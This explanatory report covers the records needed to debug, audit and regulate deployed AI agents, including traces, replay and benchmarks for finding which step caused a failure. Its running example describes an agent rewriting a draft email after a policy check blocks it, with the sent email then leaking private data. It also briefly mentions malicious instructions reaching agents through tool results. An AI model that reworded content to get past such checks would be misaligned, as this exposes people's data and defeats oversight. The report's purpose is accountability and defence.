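# What developers, auditors and regulators need to know about deployed AI agents

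## Who needs to know what a deployed AI agent did?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, with little human involvement in between. The tools are ordinary software, such as a database, an email service, a payment system or a program that edits files. When a customer complains about a late order, a customer-service agent can look up the order, issue a refund and schedule a call, while a chatbot can only reply with text. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists customer service among the common uses of agents, along with screening job applications, paying invoices and writing code.

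The word "agent" has no settled definition. The EU's AI Act does not define it, and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges the lack of consensus in its guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Most accounts agree that an agent plans and acts with some independence toward a goal that a user has set. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt distinguishes tools from actors. Kolt points out that a person who uses a language model picks a narrow task and stays largely in control, whereas an agent can work through an open-ended goal on the person's behalf.

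When an AI agent causes damage, its developers need to know what it did so that they can fix it. Auditors need evidence they can check for themselves, and regulators need to know whether the company followed the law. All of them depend on records made while the agent was running. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most agent systems in use leave too little evidence to establish with confidence what happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. It is a position paper whose evidence comes only from open-source projects, so its conclusions about commercial systems rest more on argument than on measurement.

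### How one run works

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The model is a large language model, such as Claude or GPT, that produces text and requests. The harness, which many researchers call the scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies instructions, memory and tools and carries out the model's requests. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files and systems it can reach. The meaning of "harness" varies a little. That essay limits it to instructions and guardrails, while Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) also includes the loop, the tools and the management of what the model reads.

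A run is a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents follow much the same pattern:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which usually runs on the supplier's servers.
3. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with particular inputs.
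4. If the model has returned a tool call, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.

A single request from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that in the great majority of cases the builder's application runs the tool. The model receives only a description of the tool and, later, its result, so it never connects directly to a database or mail server. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement. Anthropic's servers run a few tools, including web search and code execution, and may run several searches before the builder receives a response listing what ran. Whoever runs a tool is best placed to record what it did.

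Even the builder can't read some of the traffic. When a long run exceeds the model's context window, the most text it can handle in one call, Codex replaces the accumulated history with a shorter substitute. According to Bolin, OpenAI encrypts part of that substitute. It also encrypts the model's reasoning from earlier steps and gives the builder a summary of it. A builder who saves every message therefore still can't read everything that shaped the next step.

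### One email, step by step

Nian and colleagues repeatedly use one example. A company's agent, working on behalf of an employee, reads customer records, queries an outside service and drafts an email. A policy check blocks the draft. The agent rewrites it and tries again, a human approves the second version, and the agent sends it. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed private data.

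In the loop, the model would receive the block as the result of its first attempt to send, and its next request would be the rewritten email. The harness, or some system beside it, handles the check and the approval, so a record of the model's inputs and outputs might contain little trace of either. The employee may have seen only a closing message that the email had been sent.

### Who holds which records

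One company can train the model, build the agent and use it, but often several companies share the work. The January 2026 version of IMDA's framework describes a chain from model developers, through the providers of agent systems and tools, to the organisation that deploys the agent and the people who use it. An update in May added best practices and case studies on multi-agent systems and third-party agents, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

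| Party | Role | Records it normally holds |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Trains the model and runs it for customers | Prompts and responses, and the accounts behind them, unless a contract limits storage |
| Builder, or developer | Writes the harness and connects the tools | Code, instructions and test results; logs of runs if it hosts the agent |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work under its own authority | Customer database, mail records, approvals and internal policies; logs of runs on its own systems |
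| Tool provider | Operates an outside service that the agent calls | Requests that reached the service, and its replies |
| Auditor | Checks claims about the system against stated criteria | Whatever the other parties hand over or open to inspection |
| Regulator | Enforces the law | Documents and logs that companies submit or that it demands |

An internal auditor works for the organisation being audited, while an external auditor depends on the access that the organisation grants or the law compels. EU law calls whoever puts an AI system on the market the provider and whoever uses it the deployer. Nannini and colleagues write that when an agent is built on another company's model, the law regulates both the model and the system around it, and the two companies may have quite different duties.

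Suppose the company in the email example bought its agent from a software vendor, which rents the model from an AI company. The AI company could find the prompts that contained the customer's data, but it would not see the mail server. The recipient, or an authority acting for the recipient, has the email but cannot see the prompts. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) calls this the observability gap and proposes a way to bridge it when nobody knows whose agent it was. The authority places distinctive text where the agent will read it, then asks the model supplier to search its logs for that text within a narrow time window. This works only if the supplier has kept logs. Some OpenAI customers have opted for Zero Data Retention, and Bolin notes that OpenAI keeps these customers' decryption keys but none of their data.

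Vendors also differ in what they let their customers see. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Ten provided detailed traces of the agent's actions with visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only notified users when they hit a limit. The index relied on public information and correspondence with the companies, not product testing, so some vendors may offer more than they advertise. As described in the index's case study of HubSpot's agent builder, the platform cannot foresee every setting in which a customer will use an agent, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

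### Logs, traces, audits and compliance files

A log is a stored list of recorded events, such as the agent querying the customer database or the mail service accepting a message. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a demanding version that records every input and output of every component. For the model, this covers prompts, outside material such as web pages, reasoning, planned actions and final outputs. Filters and other parts of the harness have their own logs. Logs this detailed will often contain personal data.

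A trace links the events of one run so that a reader can follow which step led to which. In the email example, it would connect the blocked draft to the rewrite, and the rewrite to the approval. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found that existing methods may record each component in detail and still miss the dependencies between components, which a trace needs. It also found that later analysis cannot faithfully restore evidence that was not recorded during the run.

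Debugging means finding the cause of a fault and removing it. An audit tests a claim against evidence, for instance the claim that no customer data leaves the company without approval. Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that are often confused. Accountability, the goal, is the ability to determine whether the system complied and to assign responsibility. Auditing is the process of working that out from evidence. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for that process to succeed.

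Compliance documentation is the file a company uses to show that it has met a law or a standard. It typically contains a description of the system, a risk assessment, test results and the names of the people in charge. Much of it describes how the agent should work, so a company can have a complete file but no record of what happened to the first draft of an email.

### Why agents are harder to account for than chatbots

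When a model only answers questions, the prompt and reply contain much of the evidence. Staufer and colleagues observe that harm from such a model often passes through a person who chose to act on the reply, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. An agent's effects lie outside the conversation, in changed files, completed payments and delivered mail, so an investigator has to check the mail server, for example, as well as the agent's closing message. Some effects are also hard to undo. IMDA contrasts an agent that emails people outside the organisation with one that schedules meetings.

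An engineer can read a conventional script and work out the paths it may take, but in an agent the model chooses each step based on the result of the last one. In an example from Anthropic, an agent is filing expense receipts when the company's system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly limit. The agent pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy, a step nobody had planned. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), runs range from a handful of model calls to thousands of steps, sometimes with several branches at once. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) therefore recommends describing a security incident as the whole trajectory that led to the harmful state.

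Running the agent again is good evidence of what it can do but weaker evidence of what it did, because the second run may not reproduce the fault. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and the software typically picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce two different emails. Someone may also have edited the customer's record since the first run, and outside tool servers can change the list of tools they offer, even in the middle of a conversation.

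Agents can also delegate work to other agents. Anthropic's coding product can hand parts of a task to subagents that work in parallel, and Anthropic concedes that such work is "no longer neatly visible as a single thread of actions". Nian and colleagues describe a case in which one agent passes a task to another, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log records the second agent's call, but not that the first agent started the task or that the system picked the add-on during the run. When several copies of an agent are running, the agent's name may not show which copy acted, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a separate identifier for each.

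Every hand-off between companies scatters the evidence further. Each vendor may hold part of the trace in its own format, and people copy an agent's output into reports and support tickets that don't show where it came from.

### What each party asks about the email

The developer asks why it happened. Perhaps the database query returned more of the customer's record than the task required. The policy check may have detected an account number but missed a home address, or the rewrite may have kept the private detail in different words. Or the human approver may have seen only a short summary of the message. Each fault has a different remedy, and some of the faults are in parts of the system that the developer does not run.

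An auditor needs to know whether the agent broke a rule and whether anyone can prove it. If company policy requires human approval for every email that contains customer data, the auditor needs to know that the approval given applied to the text that was sent. The evidence also has to convince people who have no reason to take the company's word. Even then, the vendor, the deployer and the employee who clicked "approve" may dispute who is responsible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that organisations assign accountability to named roles beforehand, so that it does not depend on finding one decisive actor afterwards.

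The regulator asks whether the company met its legal duties. The answer may differ from the auditor's, because an agent can follow every internal rule and still disclose data unlawfully. A company can also breach a record-keeping duty by failing to keep a record of an email that harmed nobody.

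## How do the information needs of developers, auditors and regulators differ?

An engineer could find the fault behind the disclosed email by reading its full trace, but the same trace would not show a regulator which legal duty it bears on. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) therefore assigns each audience its own material: debugging traces for developers, reproducible evidence of known origin for auditors, and compliance documents and incident records for regulators. The researchers drew this scheme from published research and did not test it on users. The table below extends it to timing and trust.

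| | Developer | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Why did it happen, and what change will stop it? | Did the agent break a stated rule, and what proves it? | Did the company meet its legal duties? |
| Unit of interest | A step in one run, then other runs with the same fault | A claim, tested on one run or a sample of runs | A company and its system, sometimes a whole market |
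| Detail wanted | Everything the model read and returned, with tool results and software versions | The records that bear on the claim, with their origin | Risk assessment, description of controls, incident record; logs if needed |
| Timing | During the run or soon after a failure | At agreed intervals or after a dispute, often months later | Mostly after the event |
| Whom the reader must trust | Suppliers of the parts the developer cannot see | As few people as possible, least of all the company under audit | The company, unless someone independent has checked its account |
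| A good answer | A cause that explains the fault and a fix that removes it | A conclusion that another auditor would reach from the same evidence | A finding that ties a company's conduct to a particular duty |

### The table applied to the email

The developer starts from the private detail in the sent email and works back to a cause. An auditor often starts from a claim, for instance that a human approved the message. According to *LEDGER* (2026), which presents a tool for reviewing agent sessions, the reviewer then asks what supports the claim, where the evidence is, what action produced it and whether any check validated it. With a flat log, the reviewer has to piece those links together by hand. A data protection authority would start from the law and ask what the company had done to keep personal data secure.

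A developer may need to examine a single step, such as a database query that returned a home address along with the order number. After finding the fault, the developer has to find every other email it affected. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, treats these as separate goals and adds a third, examining many agents together. An auditor who wants to know whether staff approve all emails containing customer data needs a sample of runs, since one properly approved email is little evidence about the rest. A single unapproved email is enough to disprove the claim that staff approve them all.

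Regulators usually deal with individual companies, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that supervisors should also look for risks that arise when many firms share the same AI technology. If fifty companies had bought the same email agent, a flaw in its policy check could cause data leaks at all of them, and each company would see only the complaints it received.

More detail does not always help. The developer may need all the text the model read before it rewrote the draft, and the version of the policy check that blocked the first attempt. An auditor testing the approval can ignore most of this, but needs both the exact text the approver saw and the exact text the mail server sent. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) warns that access to a system's internals does not guarantee usable evidence, because the auditor still has to show that each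 item is relevant to the conclusion. The regulator might start with the company's risk assessment and its description of the approval process, and ask for the trace only if those documents conflict with the complaint.

Developers want information immediately, ideally while somebody can still stop the agent from sending a second email. Auditors may arrive months later, after the person who approved the action has left the company, and depend on the records someone chose to keep. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, regulators also oversee companies mainly in retrospect, using information and analysis the companies provide. The paper recommends making more of a system's behaviour observable while it runs. That would require automation, and the paper points to the Mills Review, which has recommended that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority develop a supervisory model that uses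 AI agents.

The three roles differ most in how far they can trust the records. Developers can generally rely on logs they set up themselves, but they have to trust the model supplier about anything it encrypts or summarises. The company an auditor examines has produced most of the records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the leading AI companies, recommends that auditors be free of commercial influence and define their own criteria. Otherwise the vendor of the email agent could limit the audit to whether the approval button works and leave out whether approvers ever saw the whole message. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* also treats an agent's own account of what it did as a claim to test.

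The developer can test an answer by narrowing the database query, running the agent several times and checking whether the address still appears. Auditors can judge theirs against professional standards. *Frontiers in FinTech* (2026) explains that the financial audit standards ISA 500 and PCAOB AS 1105 require sufficient and appropriate evidence, and that evidence from independent sources is less open to error or manipulation than evidence from one channel. In the email case, the vendor's trace, the company's mail server and the recipient's copy would be three such sources. A complete set of documents can still be a poor answer for a regulator. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes a real risk that oversight becomes a formality when the information is too limited to reveal problems or the reviewers lack the expertise to use it.

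### What builders say they need

The table describes the information each job seems to require, which may differ from what people ask for. For *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (2024), Balayn, Corti and colleagues interviewed 71 people who developed or used large language models, from engineers to legal and risk teams, across ten private organisations. Of these, 53% brought up the design decisions behind a model, and 47% brought up why the system produced a given output. Only 9% mentioned tracing errors and outputs, and 4% mentioned logs of inputs and outputs.

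That figure for logs is probably low because most AI systems at the time were chatbots rather than agents. Stated needs alone may also be a poor basis for legal duties, because several people in the study who deployed AI systems admitted that they did not know what harms the systems could cause, and so could not ask for the relevant information.

Builders of agents talk about logs much more. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company, eight in technical roles and five in roles such as product management and design. Each had built a prototype or working tool in which several AI agents cooperate, and used it in daily work. The researchers asked what transparency meant to them and sorted the answers into three framings:

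- **Developer-focused:** seeing inside the system in order to debug it and reproduce results. One participant wanted to know at every moment what an agent knew when it made a decision, because "that's where some corruption could happen". Another wanted to see what information the agents had fetched, why they had picked a tool and how they had interacted.
- **User-focused:** clear limits on what the tool can do, short summaries of its purpose and results, and diagrams of how the agents communicate.
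- **Governance-focused:** traceable use of data, controls on privacy and licensing, and model cards, which are short documents describing a model's training data, intended uses and known weaknesses.

Naik and colleagues point out that these aims can conflict. Detail that helps a developer may overwhelm a user, and a summary for users may omit what a compliance audit needs. Raza and colleagues propose deriving several views from one shared record, including a plain summary for the user and signed evidence for the auditor. For the email agent, this would work only if the record included the approval as well as the model's messages.

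The "Catch-22" of the title came from a participant who considered transparency essential to long-term trust but saw little demand for it at the start. Prospective customers first want proof that a system works, and they require transparency only after they have come to rely on it. Another participant said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. In the email case, that would be too late to recover the blocked draft.

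All 13 participants were early adopters at the same company, and people at firms with fewer resources may see things differently. The participants were also all builders, so the governance framing is largely their idea of what auditors and regulators want.

### A survey that includes users and policymakers

Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 400 people about generative AI between October 2025 and April 2026. The sample consisted of 250 end-users, 94 builders and 56 policymakers (including AI policy advisers). Respondents rated the importance of 13 features, such as source citations, privacy information and independent audits, from 1 to 5. They also said which of these features were in an AI tool they had used recently or used regularly.

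The researchers measured the gap between importance and availability by converting the importance ratings to a scale of 0 to 100, then subtracting the percentage of people who said the feature was available, excluding those who did not know. For end-users, importance averaged about 82 and availability about 47, a gap of 35 points. The gap was 22 points for policymakers and 17 for builders, though a chart note in the paper gives 23 and 19. Average importance was almost the same in all three groups, so the gaps differ because of availability.

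A more direct question produced the same ranking. Only 28% of end-users said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

Availability here means what respondents believed was available to them. Builders may be better at finding information. Among them, 80% said that privacy information was available, compared with 66% of end-users. System cards, which document a whole AI system, were known to or used by 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers, but only 29% of end-users. The size of a gap is also hard to interpret, because the calculation subtracts the share of yes-or-no answers from an importance rating. In addition, 121 of the 400 respondents could not say whether their tool had an independent audit.

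### Similar goals, different tasks

The survey also found more agreement among the three groups than the table might suggest. When Smith and colleagues asked what mattered most in using AI tools, all three gave the same top two answers, accurate output and protection of personal data. Their goals for transparency were also broadly similar, although builders cared more than end-users about understanding how a system works, and policymakers rated independent audits higher than the other groups did.

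Priorities changed more when the task changed. Each respondent chose the three most useful features for a low-stakes factual question, then for a more serious scenario suited to their role. Among end-users, whose second scenario was a question about a headache, the share choosing a statement of the system's limits rose from 12% to 44%. Among builders, who had to select a model for a product, the share choosing at least one governance feature, such as an audit or a benchmark report, rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers' choices changed little, perhaps because they were still judging a chatbot's answer rather than making a regulatory decision.

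The table's columns therefore describe tasks better than they describe kinds of people. Everyone in the email case wants private data to stay private. To achieve that, whoever repairs the agent needs the database result, and whoever tests the approval needs the approved text. One person may do both jobs. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of integrated AI systems, found that nearly 75% of the audits took an internal approach. Developers and managers often had significant roles in them, possibly because they already had the necessary access. A developer in that role has to answer the same question as an independent auditor, but isn't independent.

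The survey's 13 features did not include traces of agents' actions, so it cannot show whether any group wants them. None of its scenarios involved an agent that had caused harm. The policymakers surveyed worked on or advised about AI rules, which is different from investigating a particular company. The researchers recruited 290 respondents through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and 110 through professional networks, so the percentages may not hold for each profession as a whole.

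### Studies of auditors and regulators

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build audit tools. Neither Smith and colleagues nor Naik and colleagues studied auditors separately. The interviewees worked at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms. Access to data was among their most frequent complaints, and many distrusted data from channels that companies controlled. Companies often left out how they had sampled the data, where it came from or which version of the model had produced it. Some auditors also had to disclose a study's purpose to get access, which could compromise the result.

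These complaints support the table's entry on trust, but other answers don't fit the auditor's column as neatly. One journalist said inside access could be "a trap" because it gives such a limited view, and preferred to analyse a system's outputs from outside. An auditor from a civil society group asked, "What are we auditing for?" Many audits begin without an agreed standard, unlike the email case, which has a company rule about approval. The interviews took place before agents were widely used, and the researchers found participants largely through their own contacts.

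People who use an audit's findings also have information needs. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) includes interviews with four e-commerce practitioners whose work involves evaluating AI systems or managing their risks. Using material from earlier audits, they prioritized the findings and described the evidence they would need before acting on them. In the email case, the person using the findings might be a manager deciding whether a finding about approvals justifies suspending the agent.

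Evidence about regulators is thinner. Chen (2026), in *Transparency and Explainability*, summarises a roundtable that the research programme AI Singapore held in February 2024 with officials, companies and academics. Its list for regulators covers compliance in data use and model performance, as well as risks and limitations. The list doesn't include what a system did on a particular occasion. It also treats auditing as a task for regulators and has no separate column for auditors.

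For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024), Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova showed real model cards and similar documents to 19 people, 13 from civil society and six from law or regulation. Participants objected that the documents described the model but said little about its uses, which is where harm occurs. They wanted to see the policy choices behind seemingly technical decisions, and suspected companies of publishing documents mainly for their most presentable systems. In the email case, a model card would describe the language model but not who decided that approvers should see only a summary. Some people refused to take part in the study because a technology company funded it, so the sample may lean towards people more favourable to the industry.

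These studies all rely mainly on what people say they want, and none observes the three groups working from the same record of an agent's run. The future work listed in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes research on how developers, auditors and regulators actually use such records and field experiments on whether keeping an audit trail changes anyone's behaviour.

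## What does a developer need to find out why an agent failed?

An agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. A conventional program that crashes often stops at the faulty line and reports an error, but an agent's failure may come from an early decision whose effects appear only many steps later. In the email case, every tool worked, and only the recipient's complaint revealed the problem.

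To debug a failed run, the developer reads its record, finds where the agent first went wrong, recreates the situation at that point, and changes one thing before running the agent again. These steps depend on what the harness saved during the original run.

### Recording the run as spans

Tracing software usually stores a run as a set of spans. A span is a timed record of one operation, such as a call to the model or to a tool, and it can contain smaller spans. For the email, the trace could look like this:

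- Agent run (5 min 14 s)
  - Model call: requests the customer's record and an outside service (2 s)
  - Tool call: customer database (1 s)
  - Tool call: outside service (1 s)
  - Model call: drafts the email (4 s)
  - Tool call: send email (1 s)
    - Policy check: blocks the draft (1 s)
  - Model call: rewrites the email (3 s)
  - Tool call: send email (5 min)
    - Policy check: passes the draft (1 s)
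    - Human approval (4 min 58 s)
    - Mail server: accepts the message (1 s)
  - Model call: reports that it has sent the email (2 s)

The nesting shows that the check and the approval were part of sending the email. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) note in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* that the layout depends on both the agent and how the builder set up the recording.

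OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what software does, includes conventions for generative AI. These give model calls and tool calls a common format, so a developer can use one viewer to read traces from agents built with different frameworks. The conventions don't cover whether what the agent did was correct.

According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), current tracing formats include timestamps, component roles and tool call identifiers. They lack labels for how trustworthy or sensitive a piece of text is, and they don't record where stored memories came from or how many times an agent has used a single approval. They also don't show which of the user's instructions disappeared when the harness shortened the history.

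Shah and Kathrotia tested how much these gaps matter. They wrote software that records every transfer of information between the model's context, its memory and the outside world, then planted faults in 120 runs. Working backwards through these fuller records located the exact faulty step in 98.3% of runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone and 10.8% for spans in the OpenTelemetry style. The researchers designed both the faults and the records used to find them, so the difference in everyday use is probably smaller.

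### What to save for a rerun

Many logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) measured how much this omission hinders diagnosis, using 220 failed runs from three agent systems. With full traces, the best method that did not rerun the agent found the responsible step in about 30% of cases. Without the inputs and the description of the system, it found the step in 17%. Its accuracy in naming the responsible agent or component fell less, from 66% to 54%.

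To rerun the email case, a developer would need at least the following:

| What to save | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | A different version may write a different email |
| Full prompt at every step | It includes standing instructions, tool descriptions and any summary that replaced earlier messages |
| Settings | They control how random the model's choices are and how much it can write |
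| Tool inputs and outputs | Someone may have edited the customer's record since, so the saved result has to stand in for a new query |
| Memory | The agent may have read a note from an earlier session |
| Retries and errors | The blocked first draft influenced the second |
| Handoffs | They show what one agent passed to another, or to the human approver |
| Code and environment | The rerun needs the same harness, policy check and files, and the same state of any random-number generator |

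### Finding the first wrong step

An error often becomes visible only after the step where it began. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which several agents try to find the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and later steps repeated the mistake in the final answer. A developer who corrected only the final answer would leave the misreading in place.

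To find out why an agent failed, a developer needs to find the step that contains the decisive error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as decisive if the run would have succeeded had that step's action been replaced with a correct one, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to fit. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the decisive one.

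Chen and colleagues instead assign the failure to a later component if it was supposed to catch the error and missed it, because until then the run could still have recovered. Suppose the database query returned a home address that the agent didn't need, and the policy check missed it in the second draft. Zhang and colleagues would assign the failure to the query and Chen and colleagues would assign it to the check, but the developer should probably fix both.

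### Changing one thing

Reading a trace can suggest a cause but can't prove it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label assigned by reading a finished run can't separate a cause from something that happened alongside it. They ran into this problem when they studied how malicious instructions reach agents in a safety dataset. Responses from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the test tasks. The first figure therefore mostly reflected how the dataset's makers built it, not how dangerous such services are.

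Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend restoring the run to a saved state, changing only the suspected part of what the agent sees, and letting the run continue. The developer can repair an error in the history, insert one, attribute the same text to a different source, or replace part of the history with neutral text of the same length.

In the email example, the developer could restore the run to the point just before the first draft and delete the address from the database result. Because the model's output varies, the developer would need to rerun both the altered and unaltered versions several times. If the address appeared in eight of ten unaltered reruns and in none of ten altered ones, the developer would have good evidence that the query affected the email. Testing the policy check would take a separate experiment, with the address left in the database result.

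### Why a replay may diverge

Even a careful restoration can leave out part of the original state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model could add randomness. Restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

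A developer who compared the copies only with each other would have concluded that the replay was exact. Comparing final results would not have shown otherwise, because all the runs had the same outcome.

The server that runs the model can also retain cached results from an abandoned attempt, because servers store the results of text they have already processed to avoid repeating the work. Shah and Kathrotia report that in an experiment on seven families of models with published weights, leftover cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the discarded text. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. They expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session open between attempts.

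An exact replay may be impossible with a rented model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not get one from the hosted service they tried. Without an exact replay, the developer has to compare how often the fault occurs with and without a change, which takes more runs and costs more.

Replay helped only slightly in Chen and colleagues' tests. Letting a model rerun the agent to check its diagnoses raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30.3% to 33.3%.

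### How well people and models locate faults

Zhang and colleagues built the first widely used test, the Who&When benchmark. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents cooperate, mostly on questions that require searching the web or reading files. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. The labeling took about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure, and the experts were initially unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

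Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using language models to identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. The models read the whole log at once, judged one step at a time, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and only 14.2% for the step.

Chen and colleagues' annotators also found steps harder to identify than agents. Their independent labels scored 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Both teams settled their differences by discussion and treated the agreed labels as correct, so neither measured how often a single developer would be right. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from the logs provided, which contain only outputs.

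The other early benchmark, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), uses traces more like those that companies collect. It contains 148 OpenTelemetry traces of agents doing research or repairing software, with 841 labelled errors. Models had to identify the location and type of each error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%, and some traces were too long for the models to read in full.

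Results improved a great deal in 2026. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps relied on which earlier information, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. It found the exact step in 52.7% of the Who&When cases and came within three steps in 71.7%. The best of seven other methods using the same model found the exact step in 43.5%. Guo and colleagues' method checks at each handoff whether the receiving agent used the information correctly. Without being given the correct answer to the task, it scored 54.0% on the benchmark's automatically generated systems and 31.0% on its longer runs from a hand-built system, or about 47% overall.

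The system built by Madvil and colleagues, who work for the evaluation company Deepchecks, judges each span separately and also assesses the agent's overall behaviour. On TRAIL, they reported that 61.6% of the errors it identified in the research traces matched a labelled error, and 63.8% in the software traces. When the same model, GPT-5.4, read a whole trace at once, it scored 14.6% and 1.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from dividing up the work. Missed errors don't lower these scores.

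*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the method closest to the email case. It starts from a user's complaint, traces it back through the run and asks a model which hypothetical repairs would resolve it. In a test on 50 telecommunications runs in which users had objected to something the agent did, the method found at least one true cause in 47% of runs, but only about a fifth of the steps it named were causes. Using a more capable model did not reliably improve the results.

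### What the scores hide

Errors made early in a run can be harder to find. *TrajAudit* (2026), which examines coding agents, found 54% to 57% of errors made in the middle of a run but only 19% to 26% of those in the first fifth. An early mistake leaves little correct behaviour to compare it with, and its effects can build up for a long time before anything looks wrong. The unnecessary database query in the email case would be such a mistake.

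Knowing which agent was at fault can also make a developer think they understand a failure better than they do. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports a test in which a model identified the correct agent in 59.8% of cases and the correct step in 6.9%. A developer told only that "the email agent" was at fault would still know very little about what went wrong.

A benchmark's construction can make a method look better than it is. Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to Who&When, has 12,326 failed runs. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, the benchmark's makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. Each case therefore has a clear right answer, and Deng and colleagues scored 80.3% on 300 of the text cases. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and some of the files contain clues to where they are.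 Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 runs from one system, the planted step was the only one that didn't match the system's progress log. They removed this clue before testing.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step as the point of failure was correct 67% to 96% of the time in their collection of failed customer-service runs. Most of the agents had stopped before finishing, and by convention the label in such cases goes near the end. Replay could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did little better than guessing. They recommend reporting how far a method beats such simple rules. Several published methods still clearly beat them on other datasets.

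For now, these tools are better at narrowing the search for an error than at pinpointing it. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that its method came within five steps of the labelled error 72.8% of the time on its own set of tasks. That could save a developer hours on a run of several hundred steps, but they would still have to test the suspected cause.

### From a claim back to its evidence

A developer may also want to check what the agent said about its own work. *LEDGER*, published in August 2026, describes a program that runs alongside a coding agent and builds a map connecting the agent's claims to the actions and checks behind them. The program copies the session's transcript unchanged and sorts it into messages, tool calls and results. A language model then groups these records into small pieces of work, such as a command and its output, and those into phases such as inspection or validation.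 Finally, it adds labelled links, which might show that a command produced a file, a test checked a change, or a result supports a claim.

In one demonstration, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. After the first version passed its tests, the agent looked at how similar functions handle missing data, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. Its closing message mentioned a single successful run, but the map showed which test had covered which part of the code. In the other demonstration, an agent analysed air-quality data, and a reviewer could trace the final report back through its tables and plot to a script the agent had repaired after a crash.

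In the email example, such a map should link the claim "a human approved the message" to a record of the approval. If the link were missing, the developer would know to investigate. But the language model that draws the map can also make mistakes, and it may draw a different map the next time. *LEDGER* therefore treats the map as an aid and keeps the original records available. The only evidence that the map is useful comes from the two demonstrations, which did not measure how accurate the links are or whether reviewers find more faults with the map than without it.

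### What the model's written reasoning adds

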